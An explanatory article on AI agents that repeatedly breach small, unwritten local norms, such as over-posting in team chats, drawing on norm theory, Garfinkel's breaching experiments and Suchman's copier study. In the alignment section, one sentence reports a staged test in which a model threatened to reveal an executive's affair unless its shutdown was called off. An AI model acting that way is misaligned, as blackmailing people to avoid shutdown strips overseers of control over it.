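# Chronic minor norm violations by AI agents as a distinct alignment problem

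## What a chronic minor norm violation is

An AI agent commits a chronic minor norm violation when it repeatedly breaches a local, usually unwritten expectation because it does not learn from earlier breaches. Each breach does little harm. The agent typically finishes its task but misjudges something that the people around it take for granted, such as how long a message should be, whom to disturb, or when to leave a document alone. The subject lies between AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and the much older study of social norms in sociology, anthropology and economics.

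### An assistant in a team channel

Suppose eight people share a workplace chat channel and add an AI agent to it. They tell the agent to keep the project tracker up to date, confirm every update and be thorough. On Monday morning a designer writes that the new icons are in the shared folder, and six colleagues react with a thumbs-up. The agent correctly enters the icons in the tracker, then posts three accurate paragraphs thanking the designer, describing the files, listing the tasks that can now go ahead and offering to draft a review plan. By evening it has posted forty replies like this.

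The agent broke no instruction, so checking its log against its instructions would turn up no violation. It did break an expectation that people in this channel acknowledge a message with an emoji, but no document includes that expectation, and the members may never have stated it. On Tuesday someone replied "wow, ok", and on Wednesday two people muted the channel. None of them mentioned length or emoji, and on Thursday the agent posted as before.

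Nobody would bother to complain about the post on the icons, which takes eight people ten seconds each to read, or eighty seconds in total. Forty such posts a day take up 53 minutes of the team's time, or nearly four and a half hours over a working week. The agent's posts also make a colleague's question harder to find, and the people who muted the channel will not see it at all.

The example is invented, but something similar has happened. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that their own company had placed in more than 20 teams, where it produced over 11,000 responses in five months. They interviewed 17 people who worked with it. One said that the agent spammed chat threads until the team's chat lost its focus. Another said that colleagues use emoji reactions to show that they have seen a message or that someone has dealt with it,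 and that the agent's reactions muddled those signals. A third had seen requests for help go unanswered because people took the agent's reaction to mean that someone was handling them. Teaching the agent to use emoji would not have been enough, because it also needed to know what an emoji meant to that team. The researchers chose participants for their varied experiences, so the interviews show how such friction arises but not how often.

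Companies that sell workplace agents have run into the same problem. Microsoft's *Building Agents for Teams* (2026) warns developers that a reply which helps one member of a group may interrupt five others, and that an agent without lighter options will add another message. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026), on an agent that works in Slack channels, says that "an annoying agent is worse than an unhelpful one." The company wants the agent to say nothing in response to most messages in most channels. An earlier version judged each message on its own. Anthropic then gave the agent the wider conversation, its memory and any standing instructions, and reports that it became roughly 30% better at deciding when to speak.

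### Norms, sanctions and habits

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps, such as sending messages, editing files or moving a vehicle, rather than only answering questions. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from the US standards institute NIST, similarly describes agents as AI "capable of autonomous actions".

A norm is a group's shared expectation about what behaviour is acceptable, which members maintain through their reactions when someone breaks it. A sanction is any reaction that marks the breach, from silence or a joke to exclusion. The "wow, ok" and the muted channel were both fairly typical sanctions. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) points out that people mostly sanction through signals such as avoidance or withdrawn cooperation, which seldom reveal which rule the offender broke.

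A local norm holds in one team, household, street or online group and may be reversed in the next. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "norm" for standards that hold among large numbers of people who are mostly strangers to one another, so they would call one team's emoji practice a "narrow-scope convention". Wynn and colleagues use "norm" for the standards of both workplace teams and nation states. The wider usage suits this subject because the groups involved are often very small.

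A group can do something regularly without it being a norm. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) borrows an example from animal research: if every animal in a dry landscape drinks at the same water source, the landscape explains the pattern and no animal enforces it. The paper proposes three tests for a norm, which the team channel can illustrate.

1. **Regularity.** Do the members' ways of acknowledging a message become more alike? If not, there is nothing to explain.
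2. **Social maintenance.** Take away the means by which members reward or punish one another. Does the practice fade? If the thumbs-ups carried on only because the chat program blocked written replies, the software would be the explanation. A practice that outlives its enforcement still counts if the group enforced it earlier.
3. **Multiple equilibria.** Do similar groups settle on different practices? One team might use thumbs-ups, another the typed word "ack", another full sentences.

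The third test is needed because a norm could have been different, whereas social pressure can also push every group towards the same behavior. High-speed trading firms constantly react to one another, and all end up racing towards the fastest speed technology allows. No firm can punish another for being fast, and no group of firms settles on a slower pace.

*NormGym* (2026), a test of how language models pick up the norms of simulated communities, similarly defines a norm as a public division of behaviour into what is allowed and what is forbidden. Sanctions that everyone can see uphold the norm, while the physical surroundings and the agent's task do not. Because the task does not enforce the norm, the agent in the channel could succeed at its job without learning anything about the norm it was violating.

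Philosophers and economists have tended to define norms through expectations. As *Technohybridism* (2026) summarizes it, David Lewis defined a convention as a regularity that people sustain by expecting one another to conform. Cristina Bicchieri's definition of a social norm adds further conditions. People prefer to follow the norm on condition that they expect others to follow it, and believe that others expect them to follow it too and may sanction them if they don't. The expectation about what others do is called "empirical", and the one about what a person ought to do is called "normative".

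What people in a group typically do can differ from what they think members ought to do. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, had groups of language-model agents decide, over twenty rounds, how much to pay into a common pot, and privately asked each agent what members typically paid and what they ought to pay. Agreement grew on both, but it stayed weaker on what members ought to pay. The main results come from small models in an artificial game, so they are weak evidence about workplaces, but the distinction still applies there. An agent can see from the channel's log that people answer with a thumbs-up. It can learn from the log that they would mind a different response only after someone gives one, which rarely happens in a settled team. Harold Garfinkel's breaching experiments got around this difficulty by having people break everyday expectations on purpose.

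### Written rules and laws

A newcomer can look up a written rule or a law, and laws are also backed by courts and police. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) sorts norms by whether people follow them through formal means such as law or through an informal, shared understanding of what is acceptable, so it treats law as one kind of norm. Muralidharan and colleagues distinguish more sharply between norms and explicit rules, which are precise but rigid.

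A workplace's written rules can differ from its actual practice. If the staff handbook required a written confirmation of every message but the team used thumbs-ups, an agent that followed the handbook would break the norm. New employees usually learn from colleagues fairly soon which handbook rules people care about.

Some norms are also hard to write down. Leibo and colleagues call a norm explicit when people can state it in ordinary language, as with laws and proverbs, and implicit when they can only recognise cases of it. Their example is the distance at which people stand when they talk. Members of a culture notice at once when somebody stands too close, but few could give the correct distance or say how it changes depending on who is there. A member could state the emoji practice, however, and it remained unwritten because nobody had asked about it.

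### The four features

A chronic minor norm violation is a small, recurring breach of a local, unwritten norm. If any of these four features is missing, the problem is a different and often more familiar one.

The size of a violation depends more on its consequences than on the type of act. If the agent had posted everyone's salary in the channel, a single post would have been an incident, and the team would have switched the agent off and had someone investigate. In the study by Qadri and colleagues, the agent gave a team the link to a poster that its author was not ready to show. This only dismayed the author, but sharing a list of planned dismissals in the same way would have been serious.

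A breach that does not recur is a slip that any newcomer makes and colleagues forgive. Agents can repeat a breach for simple technical reasons. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, a file of standing instructions for personal AI agents, includes the warning that "mental notes do not survive a restart", so an agent loses any correction it does not save to a file. An agent's agreement is weak evidence that it will remember the correction. One participant in the study by Qadri and colleagues said that the agent answers "Sure" when told to stop responding so much, but that there is no way to tell where its memory has changed, if at all. An agent may also keep a correction but draw the wrong lesson from it, especially when the correction is as vague as "wow, ok".

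Developers can deal with a norm before release if it isn't local. Almost every workplace disapproves of insults, so one round of training covers them all. One round can't cover local norms, which can differ even between places with similar circumstances. Anagnou and Salge cite survey data from over 300 Indian villages on sharecropping, in which a landowner and a labourer divide the crop. Almost everyone within a village used the same terms, but the terms differed between villages, including those with similar soil, rainfall and size of holdings.

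Norms for agents also vary from group to group. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes an agent that Borges built and added to nine group chats with friends, each of which worked out its own norms for it. In one chat, a woman was hurt that the agent had not reacted to a photo of her baby. In the workplace study, a participant was unhappy that the agent reacted to messages with emojis at all. Borges was studying his own agent among his own friends, so the account is weak evidence of how people in general behave, but the two cases show that an agent could offend one group by following norms it had learned in the other.

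An agent that copies the human members may still violate norms. Cheng and colleagues distinguish the norms people apply to each other from the norms they apply to an AI system, and the two may differ within the same group. One participant in the workplace study said that colleagues will take time to explain things to a junior member but expect an agent to be useful right away.

Finally, when a norm is written down, violating it becomes a failure to follow instructions. Anthropic lets users tell its Slack agent, in plain language, never to respond in a channel unless someone tags it. If the agent then responds without being tagged, it has disobeyed, and anyone can check. OpenClaw gives its agent a longer list of rules, such as staying silent during casual chat or when someone has already answered, and putting at most one reaction on a message. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents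 in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces a similar template, with the added observation that humans in group chats "do not respond to every single message". Such lists help, but they cover only what somebody noticed and managed to phrase. Applying them also takes judgement that the lists cannot supply. For example, OpenClaw's agent should keep quiet when a reply would interrupt the conversation, but what counts as an interruption depends on unwritten local norms.

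### Alignment and the claim of a separate problem

An AI system is aligned, in the ordinary sense, when it behaves as its developers and users intend. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington research institute CSIS, treats any divergence from those intentions as misalignment. This includes mundane failures, such as a model missing the point of a question and advising someone to walk to a car wash. It also includes much more serious behavior, such as a model in a staged test threatening to reveal an executive's affair unless the executive called off its shutdown. Catastrophic misalignment is worse than either. In that case, an AI system pursues goals its makers would reject and causes very large or irreversible harm, so even one occurrence could be too many. Nothing in the team channel involves a hidden goal or harm on that scale, and people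 could disagree about whether the agent there was misaligned or merely mistaken.

Different researchers hold different parts of the claim that chronic minor norm violations are a separate alignment problem and differ from catastrophic misalignment in cause, detection and remedy. The claim has no single founding text. Wynn and colleagues call alignment with community norms a central challenge. They argue that the usual training methods fall short because they fit a model to individuals, or to an aggregate of individuals, rather than to the dynamics of a group. Qadri and colleagues argue that broadly capable agents can still fail at the unwritten norms of work, and recommend evaluating them inside real workflows. Neither paper sets out the full contrast with catastrophic misalignment.

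The claim raises two questions. The first is how an agent could learn tacit context, meaning what people in a setting take for granted and would struggle to list if asked. The second is how to measure the failures. Benchmarks such as SCENE, which covers group chats, can test whether a model handles an unstated norm on a given occasion, but the harm in the team channel built up over many messages and days.

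## Garfinkel's breaching experiments

In the 1950s and 1960s, the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel looked for ways to observe expectations that people follow but cannot list. His best-known method was the breaching experiment, which deliberately breaks an everyday expectation to reveal it through people's reactions. He usually had his students run these experiments, mostly on their own families and friends.

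Sociologists of the time tended to take a stable situation, such as a household or a workplace, and look for what kept it stable. In *A Conception of, and Experiments with, "Trust" as a Condition of Stable Concerted Actions* (1963), Garfinkel proposed asking instead what a person would have to do to cause trouble there. Anything that reliably produced confusion should reveal how people ordinarily avoid it. His breaching experiments became part of ethnomethodology, the study of the methods people use to make their everyday conduct orderly and understandable to one another.

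### Asking people what they mean

In one assignment, students started an ordinary conversation with a friend or acquaintance and insisted that the other person clarify ordinary remarks, without hinting that the request was unusual. Garfinkel's *Studies of the Routine Grounds of Everyday Activities* (1964), later a chapter of his book *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), reports that 23 students handed in 25 accounts. A woman in one student's car pool mentioned that she had had a flat tyre on the way to work the day before. When the student asked what she meant, she looked stunned for a moment, then gave a hostile answer that began, "What do you mean, 'What do you mean?'" (reprinted in Harvey's *Researching the Real World*, 2012). She went on to say that a flat tyre was a flat tyre and that the question was stupid.

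The other accounts are similar. When a man waved and asked a student how he was, the student asked whether he meant his health, money, studies or state of mind. The man turned red and said he was only trying to be polite and didn't care how the student was. Another student questioned his fiancée about the words she used. She answered normally for about a minute and a half, then asked why he was doing this, grew nervous and hid behind a magazine.

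The students' questions had some logic, since "How are you?" really can refer to health or money. Ethnomethodologists call this indexicality, meaning that the sense of the words depends on who says them, to whom and on what occasion. To show how much people fill in, Garfinkel had students write down a real conversation on the left of a page and what the speakers understood by it on the right. In one example, a husband told his wife that their four-year-old son had managed to put a penny in a parking meter without being lifted. She asked whether he had taken the boy to the record shop. Her question makes sense only to someone who knows that the husband had stopped at the record shop and can work out from the meter that the boy was in the car at one of the stops. The right-hand column is several times as long as the left.

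Garfinkel concluded that mutual understanding consists of work that both speakers do, rather than a set of facts on which they agree. The speakers let vague remarks pass, waited for later ones to clarify them, and counted on each other to do the same. The students who demanded definitions refused to do their share of this work.

Instructions to AI agents are also indexical, in that their meaning depends on context. In the invented team channel, the people treated a thumbs-up as confirming an update, but the agent did not. It could sensibly have asked once what they meant by "confirm", but an agent that asked about every such word would be pressing people to explain ordinary remarks, as Garfinkel assigned his students to do.

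### Lodgers in their own homes

For another assignment, students spent between fifteen minutes and an hour at home looking at everything as if they were lodgers. They told nobody, and at first they only watched. Thirty-three of them reported to Garfinkel. One described a short, stout man who came into the house, kissed him on the cheek and asked how school was. Students noticed how a relative handled cutlery or opened a door. They also noticed bad table manners and bickering, which upset many of them, and some added that their family was really a happy one. Many were glad when the time was up.

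The students had temporarily set aside what Garfinkel called background expectancies, the assumptions people use to recognise an event as one of a familiar kind. Without the family's history and the usual motives, a student who would normally have seen his father coming home from work saw only a stout man asking questions. Garfinkel described these expectancies as "seen but unnoticed". People respond to them all the time but can say little or nothing when asked what they are. They make up much of the tacit context that an agent would need to learn.

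In a second version, students also had to act like lodgers. They were to be careful and polite, use formal address, avoid personal remarks and speak only when spoken to. Of the 49 students, five refused and four tried without success. Two of those four had families who treated it as a joke throughout. In another family, the parents decided that their daughter was being nice because she wanted something.

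The remaining forty families were bewildered, and many became angry. They accused the students of being selfish, inconsiderate and rude. One student asked his mother, in front of her friends, whether she would mind if he took a snack from the fridge. She was furious, because he had been taking snacks for years without asking. A daughter who spoke only when spoken to was angrily accused of lacking respect.

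Everything the students did would have been good manners in a rented room, and was wrong only in that house, between those people. The case of the agent in the team channel is very similar, because thanking a designer at length is also polite in many places. Training an agent to be more courteous in general would not prevent this kind of mistake and could make it worse.

The families also tried to explain the behaviour, suggesting that the student had been working too hard, was ill, or had quarrelled with a fiancée. Their guesses illustrate what Garfinkel called accountability. People act in ways that others can recognise as reasonable, and they expect an explanation when someone doesn't. A family can easily put up with a stiff, formal son if they know he has just had a quarrel. When the students confirmed none of the guesses, relatives walked off, told each other to ignore the offender,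 or promised to treat him the same way. One father followed his son to his bedroom and eventually told him to move out if he couldn't treat his mother decently.

### Shops and board games

Garfinkel also told students to haggle in shops over goods that had fixed prices. They were anxious beforehand and as they approached the salesperson, but the anxiety eased once they began talking, and they were surprised to find that haggling could work. Until then, dread seems to have been much of what kept them from haggling, since they had never tried it and so had never been refused. An AI agent may have no comparable dread to prevent a first breach, so its compliance would depend more on how people react afterwards.

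In the largest of the studies, Garfinkel had 67 students play noughts and crosses against 253 people, who ranged from children to adults and from close relatives to strangers. The student invited the other player to move first, then rubbed out that player's mark, put it in a different square, and made a move as if nothing unusual had happened. The students recorded on a standard form whether the other player seemed surprised, puzzled, annoyed, amused or suspicious, and asked what the player had thought was going on. Most of the other players wanted an explanation.

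Players interpreted the move in several ways. Some thought the student was trying out a new game, and saw nothing to explain. Others suspected a joke, a test, a sexual advance or a comment on their stupidity. A player who held on to the ordinary rules would conclude that the student was cheating. Garfinkel had predicted that the more firmly players were committed to the original game, the more the move would disturb them.

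His prediction followed from an unusual definition of trust. When two people play a game, each takes the basic rules to apply regardless of personal wishes or advantage, expects them to bind the other player too, and expects the other player to assume the same. Garfinkel said that people trust each other when they treat a situation this way, which has little to do with liking someone or thinking them honest. Rawls, in *Harold Garfinkel, Ethnomethodology and Workplace Studies*, describes the same idea as a theory of work, in which colleagues understand each other only as long as they are guided by shared, taken-for-granted expectations and keep showing attention, competence and trust.

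During chess games, Garfinkel would sometimes swap pieces without changing the position, and then make his move. His opponents tried to stop him, demanded to know what he was doing and complained that he was spoiling the game. They insisted that the swap was illegal, though they weren't sure and couldn't say which rule he had broken. Before the next game, they made him promise not to do anything this time. He reported that he had not found any game whose stated rules covered every problem a slightly ingenious player could create.

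Garfinkel compared this to the fine print of a contract. Every list of rules, however long, ends with an unwritten "et cetera" that stands for the conditions the players take for granted and have never had reason to state. This "et cetera" can also loosen a rule. Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues (2023) explain in *Machine Down* that people may adapt the rules as they go along, provided that everyone involved accepts the change, and may let borderline cases pass. An agent that applied a team's written rules to the letter could therefore violate conditions that nobody had written down, or stick to a rule where the team would have relaxed it.

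### Why people got angry

Inconvenience explains little of the anger. Exchanging chess pieces did not change the opponent's chances of winning, and nobody lost anything when a son asked permission to open the fridge. Garfinkel found that in everyday life both trivial oddities, such as saying "hello" at the end of a conversation, and more obviously serious breaches, such as standing right up against someone during a casual chat, could cause anxiety, indignation and hurt. He suggested that people become indignant because the normal order of events is threatened, and that the sacredness of the particular rule matters less.

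Garfinkel regarded this order as moral as well as practical. He held that people experience their familiar routines as the right way to do things, not just the usual way. The families' accusations fit this description, since relatives called the student selfish. If the expectations had been merely practical, one would expect relatives to correct the student, as they might correct someone who had misread a timetable. Each person relies on the others to take certain things for granted, and someone who stops doing so without a reason lets them down.

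In another assignment based on this idea, Garfinkel had students talk to someone while assuming that hidden motives lay behind everything the person said. He predicted that the other person would demand an explanation and get angry when none came. In 33 of the 35 cases, the students chose friends, roommates or relatives because they were afraid of losing control with strangers. One of the two who tried a stranger kept asking a bus driver whether the bus really went down the street she wanted. After confirming it several times, the driver shouted at her in front of all the passengers.

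A married student hinted to her husband that she doubted he had been playing poker on a night when he said he had. He was hurt, and he stayed gloomy for the rest of the evening even after she confessed that it was an experiment. The next day he admitted to a lingering unease about her character. Garfinkel's prediction about anger held up fairly well. He had also expected the students to feel embarrassed, but few of those who worked with friends or family did. Many enjoyed the assignment, even though they had become genuinely angry themselves.

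One can accept these reports and still doubt the explanation. Many victims thought the student was mocking them or disliked them, so they may have been angry about the apparent insult rather than the damage to a shared order. Many of the students felt that suspecting someone of hidden motives meant assuming that the person hated them. Resentment of an insult is also moral, but it depends on believing that the other person meant it. Colleagues who regard an AI agent as clumsy rather than contemptuous would therefore have less reason to take offence.

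### How strong the evidence is

Garfinkel called the studies demonstrations rather than experiments in the strict sense, and described them, in a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Herbert Spiegelberg, as aids to a "sluggish imagination". They show convincingly that a tiny breach can cause a serious quarrel, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens.

The students wrote the reports about their own relatives for a teacher whose interests they knew, and Garfinkel printed selected extracts. The lodger study had no comparison group of students who behaved unusually at home without breaking an expectation, so some of the reaction may have been to strangeness of any kind. The five students who refused the lodger task were probably not typical. Four said they were afraid to do it, and the fifth did not want to upset a mother with a heart condition, so the study may have lost some of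 the households that would have reacted most strongly. The noughts-and-crosses study had a large sample and a scoring scheme, but the person who spoiled the game also reported how the other player reacted.

The experiments also raise an ethical objection, since the victims had not agreed to take part and some resented it even after the students explained. One student's sister, speaking for the whole family, replied coldly that they were not rats.

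Later researchers made reactions to breaches easier to count. The psychologist Stanley Milgram and his colleagues had people cut into 129 queues in New York while an observer recorded what happened. When a single intruder cut in and no other member of the team was standing in the queue, somebody objected in 54% of cases. Nobody objected to such an obvious breach nearly half the time, so an AI agent that took silence for approval would often be wrong.

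Technology designers also use breaching experiments. In *Experiencing the Future Mundane*, Crabtree, Lodge and colleagues (2024) describe them as social interventions rather than controlled tests, and argue that they need not cause trouble. They built a fictional version of television in which AI uses personal data to adapt films to the audience, and made its normally hidden workings visible to get viewers talking about what they expect from watching TV. The same approach could bring out some of a team's expectations before an AI agent joins it, but only those the designers think to challenge.

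### Random answers, ELIZA and LYRIC

Garfinkel also studied the opposite case, in which people find sense in replies that have very little. In the late 1950s he invited people to try what he presented as an alternative to psychotherapy. They asked a counsellor questions about serious personal problems through a microphone, and the counsellor answered only "yes" or "no", at random. Between answers they switched the microphone off and reflected on what they had heard. Eisenmann and colleagues report that participants still heard the replies as answers to their questions, and often said they could tell at a glance what the counsellor had in mind. When an answer puzzled them, they asked another question to find out what the counsellor had meant.

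He saw a chance to continue this work with ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1964 and 1966. ELIZA looked for keywords in what a user typed and replied according to a script. If someone mentioned a mother or father, for example, it could ask about the family, and if it found no keyword, it could print "Please go on". In its most famous script it played a psychotherapist, a role in which answering a question with another question is normal. Weizenbaum was startled that some of his office staff, who knew it was a program, wanted to be alone with it, and he put this down to delusion.

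Garfinkel worked with ELIZA at Harvard in 1967 and 1968, and with a related program called LYRIC at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1969. He thought users were doing what they do in any conversation. According to Eisenmann and colleagues, who reconstructed this largely unpublished research from his archive, users took each reply as a response to what they had just typed and made the best sense of it they could. They assumed the program was a competent partner until its replies showed otherwise. ELIZA did not meet the obligations of a conversational partner, so users did extra work to keep the conversation going, and this effort seems to have made them more satisfied with the conversation.

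Garfinkel wrote scripts for both programs that he could disrupt, to see what users had been contributing to the conversation. The analyst could read the program's rules, so anything in the conversation that the rules did not account for had to come from the person. LYRIC often broke off and announced "Machine Down", which was a result he wanted. Repair is whatever people or agents do to restore normal interaction after a breach, such as rephrasing a question. After several failed attempts at repair, users might stop treating the machine as competent. Eisenmann and colleagues see the same thing with automated telephone hotlines. Their paper is a historical study of notes, transcripts and grant proposals, so it supports this account of how users behave but does not measure how many attempts they make. Garfinkel later worked with Lucy Suchman, who applied ethnomethodology in a study of people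 using a photocopier.

This generosity can hide an agent's failures. One participant told Qadri and colleagues about requests for help that went unanswered. Nothing seemed wrong, because people had read the agent's emoji as they would have read a colleague's.

### A student and an AI agent

Garfinkel's students knew which expectation they were breaking. An agent normally does not, but people's reactions contain much the same information either way. The woman with the flat tyre called the question stupid, but did not say that acquaintances should not ask each other to define plain words. The chess players could not name the rule they were defending. An agent may learn from a "wow, ok" that something was wrong, but it is unlikely to learn what if people cannot state the expectation even after such a blatant breach.

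The students also stopped within the hour. Some families joined in at first, thinking it was a game, and then grew angry that the student didn't know when to stop. The bus driver answered patiently several times before he shouted. Repetition made people angrier in these cases, but the encounters lasted minutes, and an agent may make the same mistake every day for months. Over that time, colleagues could become angrier, get used to it, or mute the agent, an option the families didn't have. The experiments don't show which of these outcomes to expect.

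The comparison is weakest when it comes to explanation. Every lodger who explained the assignment got the household back to normal, even if some relatives stayed resentful. The explanation worked because it showed that the student had known how to behave all along and would now do so again. An agent in the team channel could not truthfully say this. It could apologize fluently, but its colleagues would have good reason to doubt the apology if the same long posts appeared the next morning. The families were angriest when every explanation they could think of had failed, and an agent may leave its colleagues without a working explanation indefinitely.

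People seem more likely to respond to an agent's breaches with irritation and then neglect than with the moral outrage Garfinkel's subjects showed. Garfinkel held that a breach confuses people only if they regard the other person as a member of the same community, playing the same game. Many people would not think of an agent that way, and ELIZA's users could stop treating it as a competent partner. This milder reaction would give the agent less to learn from.

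The et cetera clause holds no matter who breaks the rule, because it concerns the rules themselves. If the team bans long replies, the agent could obey and post forty short ones a day. If the team bans those as well, the agent might switch to emoji, and someone could take one as a promise to do the work. The team can keep adding rules, but it will usually discover a missing rule only after the agent has broken it.

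## Suchman's study of people and a photocopier

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), used ethnomethodology to study a machine designed to guide people much as a human expert would. In the early 1980s she filmed people making copies with the help of a computer attached to a large photocopier. They got stuck over misunderstandings that a knowledgeable person beside them would have noticed at once but that the machine could not detect. AI agents may repeat small norm violations for a similar reason, since an agent cannot correct a mistake if it gets no sign of it.

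Suchman (1985) described the study in her doctoral thesis, *Plans and Situated Actions*, which came out as a book in 1987. In *On rereading*, Duguid (2013) calls the book a landmark among principled challenges to the assumptions of AI and cognitive science.

### The copier and its help system

Suchman recalls in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the expanded edition of 2007, that the study began when customer service managers from Rochester, New York, came to PARC because customers found a new copier "too complicated". Xerox had advertised it with a figure in a white lab coat and the assurance that users only had to press a green button. Suchman spent about 20 hours watching new users in ordinary offices. They were visibly confused, and so was she, so she decided she needed video to work out why. She persuaded her colleagues to install one of the copiers at PARC and invite co-workers to try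 it. Scientists and engineers also had trouble, so she attributed the difficulty to this particular machine being unfamiliar.

Her colleagues set out to build a help system using the AI techniques of the day. *The Bluebonnet Expert Help System* (Fikes, 1983), a set of slides about one such PARC project, lists three jobs for the computer: get a description of the task from the user, decide how to do it, and direct the work. The system in Suchman's films followed the same pattern. Users answered on-screen questions about their originals and the copies they wanted. The system matched the answers to a stored plan and displayed the instructions one screen at a time. It registered only the users' selections on the screen and certain changes to the copier, such as someone closing a cover or putting paper in a tray, and could not see or hear the users. The last instruction on each screen called for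 an action that the system could detect, and that action brought up the next screen.

The system chose each screen by checking the plan backwards from its last step until it found a requirement the user had not yet met. This could work smoothly. When one pair decided partway through a job to reduce the page size, the cover was already closed, so the system skipped the instructions for placing the document and went straight to "Start". One of them had predicted that a start button would appear, and neither remarked on the missing steps.

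The same method later failed for the same pair. They wanted two-sided copies of a bound document, which meant first making an unbound master copy. They made it, then tried to continue without changing their description of the job, which still listed the document as bound. The system kept no record of what they had already done, so it responded with instructions for copying a bound document. One of them opened and closed a lid, hoping the machine would "think we're done". Eventually they went back and changed their answer about whether the document was bound.

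### An unnoticed misunderstanding

Suchman encouraged people to work in pairs, because two people sharing a simple job have to tell each other what they think is going on. She then arranged each transcript in four columns. The first contains everything the machine could not register, including all the talk. The second has the few actions it could register, and the third has what the machine displayed or did in response. The fourth gives the designer's reasoning for that response. In a 1986 talk, published 35 years later in *Talk with Machines, Redux* (Suchman, 2021), she compared the machine's view of the users to looking through a pin-hole.

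In one episode, a pair wanted four copies of a three-page, unbound document. On earlier copiers, people had placed pages on the glass one at a time. This copier had a feeder that took the whole document at once, and the on-screen instruction was to put all the originals in it. The pair do not seem to have read that instruction, probably because they thought they already knew what to do. The table gives a simplified transcript.

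| What the machine could not register | What it registered | What it displayed or did | The designer's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pair intend to copy one page at a time | A document in the feeder | Displayed the instruction to press "Start" | The originals are loaded |
| One looks for the button and the other points to it on the screen | "Start" selected | Printed four copies and reported that the copies were made | The job is complete |
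| One asks, "So it made four of the first?" and looks at the screen | Nothing | Continued to display the instruction to remove the original | The user should now empty the feeder |
| She removes page one to make room for page two | An empty feeder | Displayed the instruction to remove the copies | The user should now collect the copies |
| She inserts page two and looks for an instruction to do so | A document in the feeder | Displayed the instruction to remove the original again | The user has not emptied the feeder |

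The question about "four of the first" would have alerted anyone who knew the copier. The user looked at the screen as if for an answer, but the message that the copies had been made fitted her interpretation as well as the designer's. When the instruction to remove the original came back, she reasoned that she had already moved it and had put in the next page. Although every sensor had worked correctly, the pair were now waiting for the machine to copy page two, and the machine would not continue until someone took page two out.

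Suchman traced such troubles to expectations that people bring from conversation. Users took a new instruction as confirmation that they had done the last step correctly, and a long silence as a sign that they had not finished it. A repeated instruction could normally mean either that they should do the step again or that they had done it wrong. On this copier it sometimes meant that they had accidentally undone an earlier step, which a human helper would have pointed out. Several pairs closed a large lid when the screen told them to close a smaller cover inside it, which brought back the instruction to open the lid. One pair at first took this for the next step, and one of the two concluded that they must have slid the cover correctly. Her partner said that she hadn't slid anything and had "just banged it down".

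Users could also think the machine understood them when it didn't. One user began to ask where a part was, and at that moment the screen changed to a picture of it. The timing depended on how long the machine took to set its control panel, but the picture looked like an answer. Garfinkel's volunteers had made sense of a counsellor's random replies in much the same way.

Suchman chose tasks known to cause trouble, filmed only first-time users, and did not count how often each kind of misunderstanding occurred. She later called the work an uncontrolled laboratory inquiry into following instructions, rather than a study of copying in everyday office life. The transcripts therefore show how a misunderstanding can go unnoticed, but not how often this happened. An office worker who used the copier every day would presumably have learned to load all the pages.

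### Plans, instructions and access

Suchman argued that people work out their actions in response to the circumstances at hand, with plans as one resource among others. She called this situated action. AI researchers at the time generally treated a plan as something in a person's head that produces the person's actions, which would mean that a machine could identify what a person was doing by identifying the plan. Suchman argued that this view had the relationship between plans and actions backwards.

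She introduced the idea by comparing two kinds of navigator, a comparison she took from the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin. A European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off towards an island and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water against the boat. He can point to his destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman held that all action resembles the Trukese kind, however carefully planned. The European still has to handle the boat in the sea he actually meets, and his chart does not show how to do that.

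A plan is useful in the way a map is. A map can leave out most of the detail because travellers also look at the ground. Suchman claims that carrying out a plan always takes judgement that the plan does not contain, even when everything goes as intended. In her 2021 afterword, she corrects the common misreading that people follow their plans and improvise only when something goes wrong.

Instructions leave out just as much. A shopping list gives the items to buy, but not which aisle to visit first or how to choose between brands. One pair at the copier read an instruction to lift something "up and to the left" and struggled with a latch until they realised from the picture that the whole unit had to move. They used the instruction and the machine each to interpret the other. When a job succeeds, people tend to describe it by repeating the instructions, which leaves out this work of interpretation.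 The standing instruction files that developers now write for AI agents depend on the same unrecorded work.

The users had much more information about the exchange than the machine did, which Suchman called an asymmetry of access. They had the pages, the copier, the screen, each other's remarks and their own reason for making copies. The machine had only a stored plan and a few sensor readings, and its designers had to assume that each reading meant what the plan predicted. When that assumption was false, the machine had no other information to check it against. Suchman granted that a test for a single page in the feeder was easy to imagine, but a designer would have to anticipate each such misunderstanding separately, and some would be much harder to test for.

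### The reply from Vera and Simon

In 1993 the journal *Cognitive Science* published an exchange about this work and related research. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) defended the view that thinking consists of processing symbols, a view that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had helped establish. They took their opponents to claim that symbolic models cannot explain how people deal with the world, especially when reacting quickly to changing conditions, and that planning and representation are irrelevant to everyday activity. They rejected these claims and argued that situated action can be described as symbol processing.

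A symbolic program can act before it finishes a plan. It can represent what its sensors detect, choose an action, and revise the representation after detecting the result. On this account, the pair who struggled with the latch and then looked at the picture had simply updated an internal description of the machine, which a program could in principle also do.

Clancey (1993), in a reply also titled *Situated Action*, accused Vera and Simon of a category error. People create symbols such as words and diagrams and then interpret them, and he saw no reason to assume that processes in the brain are the same kind of thing. In his view, the brain's representations are neither fixed forms nor the equivalent of sentences in an inner language. *Situated cognition*, a philosophical paper on the dispute, argues that Vera and Simon rebutted many of the claims but overlooked an important reading of the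 arguments.

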